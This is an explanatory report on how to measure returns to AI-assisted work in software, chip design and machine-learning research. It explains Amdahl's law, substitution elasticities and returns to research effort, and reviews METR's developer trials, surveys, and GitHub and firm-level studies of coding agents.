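# Empirical evidence on returns to AI-assisted research in software and chip design

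## What "returns" means and how gains add up

AI-assisted research is research and engineering in which people use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work. Programmers use AI tools to complete lines of code or write whole programs from a description. Chip designers use AI to propose where to place the parts of a circuit. Researchers in machine learning, the field that builds AI systems by training them on data, use AI to write and run their experiments.

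AI developers need software, chips and machine-learning experiments to make better AI. An AI tool that speeds up this work could therefore lead to a better tool sooner, which would speed up the work again. Whether this loop accelerates or slows down depends on the returns, meaning how much more output comes from a given increase in input. But people use "returns" for several different measurements, and a figure that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

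### How a chip and an experiment come about

A chip starts as a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn the specification into logic code, which describes how data moves through the chip on each tick of its clock. Verification engineers check the code by simulating it on test inputs and mathematically proving some of its properties, and send it back when they find errors. Software then translates the code into logic gates. During layout, engineers decide where to put large blocks such as memories (a step called floorplanning or macro placement), and software places the many small cells and routes the wires between them. After further checks on timing, power and manufacturing rules, a factory makes the chip. Manufacturing takes months, and an error found afterwards can mean paying for another round of manufacturing. The programs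 engineers use in this process are called electronic design automation, or EDA.

A machine-learning experiment is a shorter cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as a change to the way a model learns, and writes the code for it. The researcher then trains one small model with the change and another without it, compares their scores, judges whether the difference is real or noise, and picks the next idea. Ideas that survive go through larger tests before a developer uses them to train a full-size model. All these trial runs use experiment compute, the computing power a developer sets aside for testing ideas. A run that takes two days on the available machines takes that long whether a person or an AI wrote the code, unless someone also makes the code more efficient. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had caught up with skilled humans at executing well-specified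 experiments but still trailed them in judging which goals to pursue.

In both software and chip design, AI can make one stage much faster without speeding up the next, which causes most of the confusion about returns.

### Four quantities

The *speedup* on a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a programmer would need an hour to fix a bug without AI and needs twenty minutes with it, the speedup is 3.

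The *gain in finished output* is the increase in final products, such as released programs or working chips. The *pass-through* is the share of a gain at an early stage that carries through to finished output. It can be small. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate that AI tools increased the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%.

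*Acceleration* is the current rate of AI progress divided by its earlier rate. It describes a whole laboratory or field, and it depends on computing power as well as people.

*Returns to research effort* (r) is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. r describes how hard the research problem is and how quickly it gets harder, while the other three measure how much AI is helping.

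*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective work over the whole job, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. It links work on tasks to progress in a laboratory.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made an argument about the limits of parallel computing that applies just as well to people. If AI speeds up a share f of a job by a factor s, and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by

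1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half of a ten-hour job is coding, a tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts five hours to half an hour. The other five hours remain, so the job takes 5.5 hours and the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, the speedup would be only 2. To make the whole job ten times faster, a tool would have to speed up more than nine tenths of it.

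The same arithmetic shows how a stage that AI has not sped up becomes a bottleneck, limiting how fast the whole task can be done. Once coding takes half an hour, the other work takes up 91% of the remaining five and a half hours. Doubling the speed of coding would then save fifteen minutes, compared with two and a half hours from doubling the speed of everything else.

Amdahl's law assumes that people go on doing the same work in the same proportions, which they generally don't. When coding becomes cheap, they do more of it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, works through the consequences with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer keeps splitting the day evenly, which now yields four documents and eight code changes. There are two obvious ways to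 compute the benefit:

- The old day's work, four documents and four code changes, used to take eight hours and now takes six. That is a gain of 33%, the same figure that Amdahl's law gives.
- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI and now takes eight, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value lies between the two if the engineer divides the day sensibly. It is 41% if value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, which is one of METR's assumptions. The gap widens quickly as the tools improve. When code changes are five times faster, METR calculates gains of 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. Timing people on the work they now choose to do will therefore tend to overstate the gain in value from AI, because some of that work, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks", is only worth doing now that it takes so little time.

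### When one input can replace another

How much the engineer gains from writing more code depends on whether extra code can make up for missing documents. Economists describe this with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aL^p + (1 − a)K^p]^(1/p)

Y is output, L and K are two inputs, and a is the weight on L. The exponent p sets how easily one input replaces the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p). At an elasticity of 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Above 1, they are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = L^a × K^(1 − a).

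Suppose both inputs start at 1, with equal weights, and L rises tenfold while K stays fixed. At an elasticity of 1, output rises to the square root of 10, about 3.2 times its old level. At an elasticity of 0.25, p is −3, and output rises only to (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. When the inputs are complements, raising L alone can't push output past a ceiling. Here the ceiling is also about 1.26, so even a millionfold rise in L would add almost nothing more.

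An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 is a realistic value for software, since Demirer and colleagues estimate it between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. Their model links several stages, from lines of code to releases, and the gain shrinks at each. With equal weights and unchanged human effort, a tenfold gain at the first stage becomes 1.26 at the second, 1.10 at the third and 1.05 at the fourth, so most of the gain is lost in the first step. A tool that gives a modest gain near the end of the chain can therefore add more finished output than one that gives a very large gain at the start.

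It matters a great deal whether K really is stuck. A programmer who saves time on code can spend it on something else, whereas a laboratory whose researchers get faster does not thereby acquire more machines. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the formula for a worker who can move hours freely. If b is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g the speedup on coding, and σ the elasticity, then

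researcher uplift = [b × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes g^b, the Cobb-Douglas result. For a tenfold gain in one of two equally weighted inputs, the two situations compare as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the other input is fixed | Output if a worker can move hours between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
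| 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models AI research as having two inputs, cognitive labor and research compute. If the two are strong complements, a lack of compute would soon limit progress even with a vast supply of AI researchers. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1 or more, there is no such ceiling, though at exactly 1, adding labor alone still brings diminishing returns. The dispute over compute bottlenecks is therefore largely about the value of this elasticity.

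### From faster researchers to faster progress

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates how much a gain in researcher productivity would speed up AI progress. Mythos is one of Anthropic's models. Suppose AI were as useful to a company as having every employee work four times faster at everything, which is a researcher uplift of 4. Assuming exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for experiment compute in research, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. But Redwood Research estimates that better algorithms account for only about two thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from training models on more computing power, which faster researchers don't increase. Overall, AI would progress roughly two thirds of 2.15 plus one third, or about 1.75, times as fast.

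These exponents are informed guesses. Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. With those values, the same fourfold uplift gives an acceleration of about 1.3 or 2.1, which is a wide range for a quantity people would like to use as a warning sign.

A headline figure can shrink considerably when these pieces are combined, so reports of "ten times faster" and "26% faster" could describe the same laboratory. If AI makes coding ten times faster, coding is half of a researcher's job, and nothing else changes, Amdahl's law gives a researcher uplift of 1.8. With the 0.55 exponent, algorithms then improve 1.4 times as fast, and the acceleration is about 1.26. If researchers instead keep spending half their hours on coding, and so produce ten times as much code, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 3.2 and an acceleration of about 1.6.

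### Diminishing, constant and increasing returns

Returns are diminishing when each further unit of input yields less than the one before, constant when it yields the same, and increasing when it yields more. These terms are ambiguous unless the writer specifies the input, because at least four inputs come up in this field.

Returns can be measured against four different inputs. The first is hours of AI use, where the question is whether an engineer who uses the tool all day gains twice as much as one who uses it for half the day. The second is the model generation. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) varies this input by randomly assigning people to an older or a newer model and giving everyone the same task and the same eight hours of human working time. The third is run time, meaning how long an AI system works on a single problem, such as one chip layout. The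 fourth is the research effort that a whole field or company accumulates over years. Returns can diminish along one of these and not along another. For example, an AI system may make little further progress on a layout in its second day, but the next model may still produce a better layout within an hour.

When research effort is the input and software efficiency is the output, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Returns are diminishing when r is below 1 and increasing when r is above 1. Doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by about 1.4 at r = 0.5, by 2 at r = 1, and by 4 at r = 2.

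Returns can be increasing even while ideas get harder to find. At r = 2, each doubling of efficiency still takes about 1.4 times as much effort as the previous one. The important threshold is r = 1 because efficiency gains can feed back into research. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers, with nothing else in short supply. At r = 2, the next doubling needs 1.4 times the effort from twice the workforce, so it takes about 0.7 times as long. At r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. At r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times the effort from twice the workforce, so it takes twice as long as the one before.

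A large acceleration therefore does not establish a high r. Better tools can double a laboratory's pace this year just by adding a lot of effective labor. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. Unless computing power grows faster, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. If the tools stopped improving, the acceleration would fade. Whether they improve fast enough depends on r and on how much of the work AI can take over.

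## Timing a coding task with and without AI

A programmer who fixes a bug in an hour with AI can't know how long the same fix would have taken without it. Repeating the fix without AI doesn't help, because the programmer already knows the answer. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is also unreliable, since those who choose to use it may already have been faster. A randomized controlled trial randomly assigns which people use AI, or which tasks they use it on. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should be alike on average except for the tool, so the difference in their times estimates the tool's effect.

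Researchers can randomize either developers or tasks. If they randomize developers, each person uses AI for every task or for none. People can then settle into one way of working, but developers differ so much in speed that the trial needs a lot of them. If researchers randomize tasks, each developer does some with AI and some without. The trial can then be much smaller because both conditions include the same fast and slow developers, but everyone has to be willing to do about half their tasks without AI.

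Many trials measure output over weeks or months, often by counting pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review. AI can raise these counts without more work getting done, for example if people split the same job into smaller pieces. Timing tasks that developers defined before the random draw largely avoids this problem.

Trials that time tasks usually report the percentage change in time. If AI changes the time by a fraction S, the speedup is 1/(1 + S). In these studies, "56% faster" generally means 56% less time, which is a speedup of about 2.3. Taking 19% more time is a speedup of 0.84.

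### METR's early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR with AI tools from February to June 2025. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

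Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They generally recorded their screens, and they reported their own time on each task, including any revisions after another programmer reviewed the code.

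The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On a plain comparison of averages, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But chance had put slightly harder tasks on the AI side, judging by the forecasts, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with a regression of roughly this form:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and e^b − 1 is the percentage change in time. By this estimate, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is much better evidence against a large speedup than for a slowdown of any particular size.

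Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result, and both groups' forecasts were further off than the developers' own.

| | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
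| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers' estimate afterwards is the most striking of these, because they had already done the work and still missed by about 40 percentage points. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about whether AI would make the work faster or slower.

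### Why AI slowed these developers down

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, and were also idle somewhat more. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it.

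Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. The projects were large and complex, and the AI was often unreliable in them. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as which odd-looking line kept an old feature working. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about AI, which helps explain why they kept using it when they didn't have to.

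Consistent with this account, the slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks developers already knew well, and several developers said AI helped most on unfamiliar work. One estimated that it saved three hours the first time they tried to use a feature of Git, a system for tracking changes to code. But these comparisons split an already small dataset, and Becker and colleagues treat them as only suggestive.

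Inexperience with Cursor probably doesn't explain the slowdown in the trial. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Another possible explanation is that developers did more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, though a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and more code isn't necessarily more valuable. Some developers also said that being in an experiment led them to use AI more than was sensible.

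The main limitation is the narrow setting. Sixteen experts worked on short tasks in mature code they knew very well, which is close to the hardest case for an AI assistant. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to change the result even in this setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could already often get the core of a task right, but it left out tests and documentation.

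### Earlier trials that found gains

Most earlier trials found that AI helped. In 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that less experienced participants gained more. In 2024, Elise Paradis and colleagues found that Google engineers completed a coding task 21% faster with AI.

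Zheyuan Cui and colleagues counted developers' output in their ordinary jobs, using field experiments in which companies gave Copilot to some developers and not others. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Copilot increased weekly pull requests by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture. In a later paper covering three field experiments, Cui and colleagues estimated an average gain in output of 26%. The estimates are imprecise, partly because many developers didn't follow their assignment. If only half the people offered a tool use it, the average difference between the groups is about half the effect on the users.

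METR's developers used newer models than those in the earlier trials, so weaker models can't explain why they did worse. The tasks probably explain a good deal of the difference from Peng's result. A basic web server is small and self-contained, models' training data contains many examples, and writing one doesn't require knowing ten years of a project's history. A review of 39 studies, cited in *One Developer Is All You Need*, likewise found that the effect of AI depends heavily on the type of task, the developer's experience and their familiarity with the code.

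Experience explains the gap with Cui's result less completely. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), developers who had been at their company for less time gained more in Cui's experiments. But Becker and colleagues class Cui's participants as experienced people working on real tasks in familiar code, much like the participants in their own study. It may matter more that Cui counted pull requests while METR timed fixed tasks. A 26% rise in pull requests and a 19% rise in time per task could both be accurate if AI led people to submit smaller pieces of work, or to take on different work.

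### The second experiment

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. By then, many programmers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, the developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomized whether AI was allowed on each one.

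With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers, a speedup of 1.22, and 4% less for the new recruits, a speedup of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called these numbers an unreliable signal, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they weren't willing to do without it. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

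Both kinds of refusal make AI look less useful than it is, even when only a few tasks are missing. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it. The other three take 6 hours each without AI and 1 hour with it. All ten would take 32 hours without AI and 15.6 with it, a speedup of about 2. If the developer keeps the last three out of the experiment, the measured speedup is about 1.1.

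The same post describes several other problems, which don't all push in the same direction:

- *Lower pay.* METR cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably drove away more of the people who had most to lose from working without AI, so it would bias the measured speedup downward.
- *Unfinished tasks.* Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the tasks left on the no-AI side were unusually quick, which again makes the speedup look too small.
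- *Several agents at once.* Developers often did something else while an agent worked. Reporting the whole wait as time on the task makes the speedup look too small. Reporting only the minutes spent on prompts, and forgetting the time lost in switching between jobs, makes it look too large.
- *Differences in quality.* Some people wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. If they did more with AI, the times understate its benefit, and if the AI-assisted code was worse, they overstate it.
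- *Different kinds of task.* Some developers chose work that suited agents. Time saved on such work can exceed the value gained, for the reasons given earlier about "Cadillac tasks".

METR (2026) considers its estimate a likely lower bound for these developers. It also thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

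*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data to see how much the effect varied. The overall speedup was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. So developers had some idea of where AI would help, which makes it more worrying that they withheld such tasks from the experiment. The 12% comes only from tasks they were willing to risk doing without AI, so it doesn't measure the gain on the tasks they withheld.

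### What people say they gained

If people won't work without AI, researchers can instead ask them how much it helps. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much AI increased the value of their work, meaning its usefulness to themselves, their team or their managers. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

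One METR survey question asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked what fraction of the value people would have produced without it. METR designed the two questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. People evidently don't have a precise figure in mind, so a company that changed the wording of its staff survey from one year to the next could mistake the resulting change in answers for progress.

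The survey's estimates may be too high for other reasons as well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually enthusiastic. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

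There is little reason to think that self-reported speedups are wrong by a constant factor, or even in the same direction. In early 2025, METR's developers believed AI had given them a speedup of 1.25, but the measured figure was 0.84, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. Applying the same correction to the survey would reduce its figure of 3 to 2. Participants in Peng's Copilot experiment, however, guessed too low, estimating a gain of about 35% when the measured gain was 55.8%. People may underestimate AI's benefit when it finishes a simple job for them and overestimate it when they spend a long time repairing its output, though two studies are too few to establish that.

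Self-reports are better for tracking a trend, if the same people answer the same questions each time. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 figure relies on year-old memories, and METR's trial shows that such beliefs can be wrong even when fresh. The answers are reasonable evidence that people find the tools more useful than they did, but poor evidence that anyone's output has doubled.

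### Trials of newer agents

Everyone used AI in the fixed-task pilot mentioned earlier, which METR published in November 2026. It compared Claude Fable 5 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on making a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speedup excludes any gain from using Opus 4.6 instead of no AI. It also comes from a single task in which a computer can measure success exactly, and agents tend to do well on such tasks.

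Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that used the older approach of randomizing people, but with researchers who hadn't yet adopted agents and so had less reason to refuse. The trial gave 400 social scientists two months of Claude Code. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but didn't submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so this doesn't rule out a later increase.

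The two groups also differed only modestly in their use of AI. For example, 34% of those with free access used it to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering an agent to late adopters when many people already used some form of AI. Researchers who had adopted agents by choice produced more than those who hadn't, and an AI grader rated their work more highly. But they may have been more productive anyway, so this comparison can't replace a trial.

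### What a sound trial of 2026 agents would need

Sample size is probably the smaller problem. In METR's first trial, the margin of error was about 0.16 on the regression's logarithmic scale. Doubling speed would be a change of 0.69, so a trial with only 16 developers could detect it clearly if their times varied about as much as before. More participants would make the estimate more precise, but wouldn't correct it if the people and tasks with the largest gains were still missing.

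Experiments that include tasks AI greatly speeds up will be expensive. If agents make a task five times faster, a job that takes four hours with AI takes twenty without it, and someone has to pay for the extra sixteen hours. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Another option is to assign only one task in five to the no-AI group, which is easier for developers to accept but makes the estimate less precise. Developers should list all the work they plan to do, with forecasts, before they know which tasks the experiment will include. Researchers could then see which tasks were left out and estimate how much that affected the result. They should also report every unfinished task, since dropping these would hide some of the extra time that work takes without AI.

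Assigning everyone the same tasks stops participants from holding back the ones that suit AI, but the result then depends on which tasks the researchers choose. A better trial would include some tasks people would choose if they didn't have AI and some they choose now that they do. As with METR's engineer, the gain in value should lie between the results for the two sets.

Measuring only one kind of time is no longer enough either. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and an agent also takes an hour but needs only ten minutes of a programmer's attention. The agent saves no elapsed time but cuts the programmer's time sixfold, which matters only if the programmer does something useful with the other fifty minutes. Researchers could account for this by randomly assigning whole weeks to work with or without AI and counting how much of an agreed list gets done, letting programmers run agents in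 parallel during the AI weeks if they want to. They would also need to record the cost of running the agents.

The work should also count as finished only after it passes review, ideally by people who don't know whether AI helped write it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 firms that agents increased code output without significantly increasing finished work, so a timer that stops when the code is written could miss much of the time a task takes.

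If hardly any programmers will work without AI for what researchers can afford to pay, researchers can still compare newer models with older ones, as METR's pilot did. Repeating the same tasks with each new model would show how quickly the tools are improving, but not how much faster programmers work with AI than without it. The longer researchers wait to measure that, the harder it will be to find programmers who still work without AI.

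## Following faster coding through to released software

A finished coding task is several steps away from a program that anyone uses. Programmers save related changes as a commit and group commits into a pull request, which they merge into the main code, usually after review. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and history. The team periodically publishes a release, a numbered version for people to install, which they may or may not use. The code-hosting site GitHub records every step up to the release, so researchers can count lines, commits, pull requests, projects and releases before and after a developer adopts an AI tool, and see how much of the gain remains at each step.

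Comparing AI users with non-users would greatly overstate AI's effect on output. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produced about four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they had a year earlier. If both figures measure the same kind of output, and non-users' output didn't change, the AI users were already producing about 3.6 times as much as non-users a year earlier.

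The main studies instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change over the same period among people who haven't adopted. If adopters go from 20 to 30 commits a month while similar developers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 6 commits, not 10. Economists call the design "staggered" when people adopt at different dates. Difference-in-differences removes any fixed difference between the groups but assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as everyone else. That assumption fails if, for example, developers take up an agent because a big project is about to start.

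### Three generations of coding tools

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining their public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot. They distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the programmer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request.

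The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison because many were probably using AI without leaving any public trace. But this method attributes any year-to-year rise in activity to AI, even if something else caused it.

These are the estimated gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

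| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 30% |

The sums match the cumulative figures that Demirer and colleagues report. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents are added and 180% once autonomous agents are added too. The final gains are about 50% for projects and 30% for releases, so pass-through from commits to releases is about one sixth. This comparison is not quite like for like, because the commit figure includes autonomous agents, which have no release estimate. Without them, commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, a pass-through of about one fifth.

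Some of the measured gain may come from people adopting tools when they are about to be busy. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if all of that increase is bias, most of the 109% gain for interactive agents remains, though the bias would account for a much larger share of the 36% gain for autocomplete.

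The figures also average each developer's percentage change, which gives a hobbyist as much weight as a full-time programmer. Suppose one developer goes from 10 commits to 20 and another from 90 to 99. The average gain is 55%, but total output has risen by only 19%. Interactive agents did raise commits more among less active developers, by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active, so the effect on the total amount of code is probably well below the headline figure.

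The release estimate is the weakest in the table. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, so it excludes anyone who published their first release with AI's help. It also varies widely by tool, from 29% for adopters of Claude Code to about zero for adopters of Codex, possibly because Claude Code users were more skilled.

### Whether better tools bring smaller gains

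Dividing each cumulative figure by the previous one gives the effect of each generation of tools. Autocomplete multiplied commits by 1.4, interactive agents by a further 1.7 (2.4/1.4) and autonomous agents by a further 1.2 (2.8/2.4). These numbers aren't enough to conclude that returns to better tools rose and then fell.

GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, interactive agents began to spread in early 2025, and GitHub's autonomous agent followed in May 2025. The factor of 1.7 therefore reflects almost three years of progress, and the factor of 1.2 only a few months. The pattern depends on what is counted. For pull requests the factors are 1.1, 1.6 and 1.4, which makes autonomous agents look much more important, as expected of a tool that produces pull requests.

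Adding the percentages is itself questionable. Many people who adopted agents in 2025 already used autocomplete, so their 109% gain came on top of a higher starting point. On that basis, interactive agents multiplied commits by 2.1, not 1.7. But agents may help least where people already had AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent. It found large gains where the agent was the project's first AI tool and minimal gains where the project already used AI tools built into the code editor, according to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026). If that holds generally, the generations of tools partly replace one another, and their gains shouldn't be added.

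Tracking a fixed group of users gives better evidence on model quality. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits stabilized under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. This suggests the better model, and not just practice, raised output. But the evidence is a single jump in commits, and there is no matching estimate for releases.

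Estimates for the older tools also vary widely. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions and applied it to over 30 million commits. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of Python functions in the United States. By tracking changes within each developer's work over time, they estimate that raising the AI-written share from zero to 29% increases commits by 3.6%. Developers with more years on GitHub accounted for all of the gain, with an estimated increase of 6.2%, although newcomers used AI more.

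That is a tenth of the 36% that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete. Part of the gap arises because 3.6% is the effect of having AI write 29% of one's code rather than the effect of adopting a tool. The classifier's mistakes also pull the estimate toward zero. But when Daniotti et al. scaled the results of earlier experiments to the same 29%, they got 6% to 16%, so their own estimate is low even on the same basis.

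### Why the gain shrinks along the way

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling percentages with the model introduced earlier, in which human effort limits each stage. They fitted the constant-elasticity formula to the autocomplete results, since autocomplete helps only with writing code, and got an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output. Starting from the 228% gain in lines, the formula gives gains of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%).

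With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, barely more than the 9% the formula gives for autocomplete. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%. If the model is right, agents must also be helping with later stages, such as preparing and explaining changes for review.

The elasticity is a rough estimate, made by fitting two parameters to five numbers. The fit assumes that every stage works the same way and that people don't shift effort toward the stages that are delaying them. Demirer and colleagues describe the exercise as only suggestive.

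The percentages may also fall for a simpler reason, that the units have grown. With interactive agents, lines rose about 8.4-fold and commits 2.1-fold, so the average commit contained roughly four times as many lines. Much of that increase could be wordy code. But commits also rose faster than releases, so the average release contained roughly 1.7 times as many commits. If the extra commits added useful features, users got more from each new version, which a count of releases doesn't measure.

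### From releases to users

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. New apps on Google's Android store increased after a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

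Total use did not rise with the number of apps. In each of the three stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure use, the apps released in a given month together received no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than those released in earlier months had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have the time and attention for twice as many. Poor quality would also matter in AI-assisted research, but a shortage of attention among phone users has little bearing on how useful a new program would be to the laboratory that wrote it. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, and three months is a short time for a new app to gain users.

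### Finished work in 718 firms

Data on public projects and phone apps leave out most commercial software, which companies write for themselves or for other businesses. Chen and Stratton studied this software using records from Jellyfish, which sells tools for tracking engineering teams. The records cover about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and include the issues, or units of planned work, that engineers close once the code is in use. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all.

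After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The older assistants had raised them by 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because not everyone at a firm that buys an AI tool uses it.

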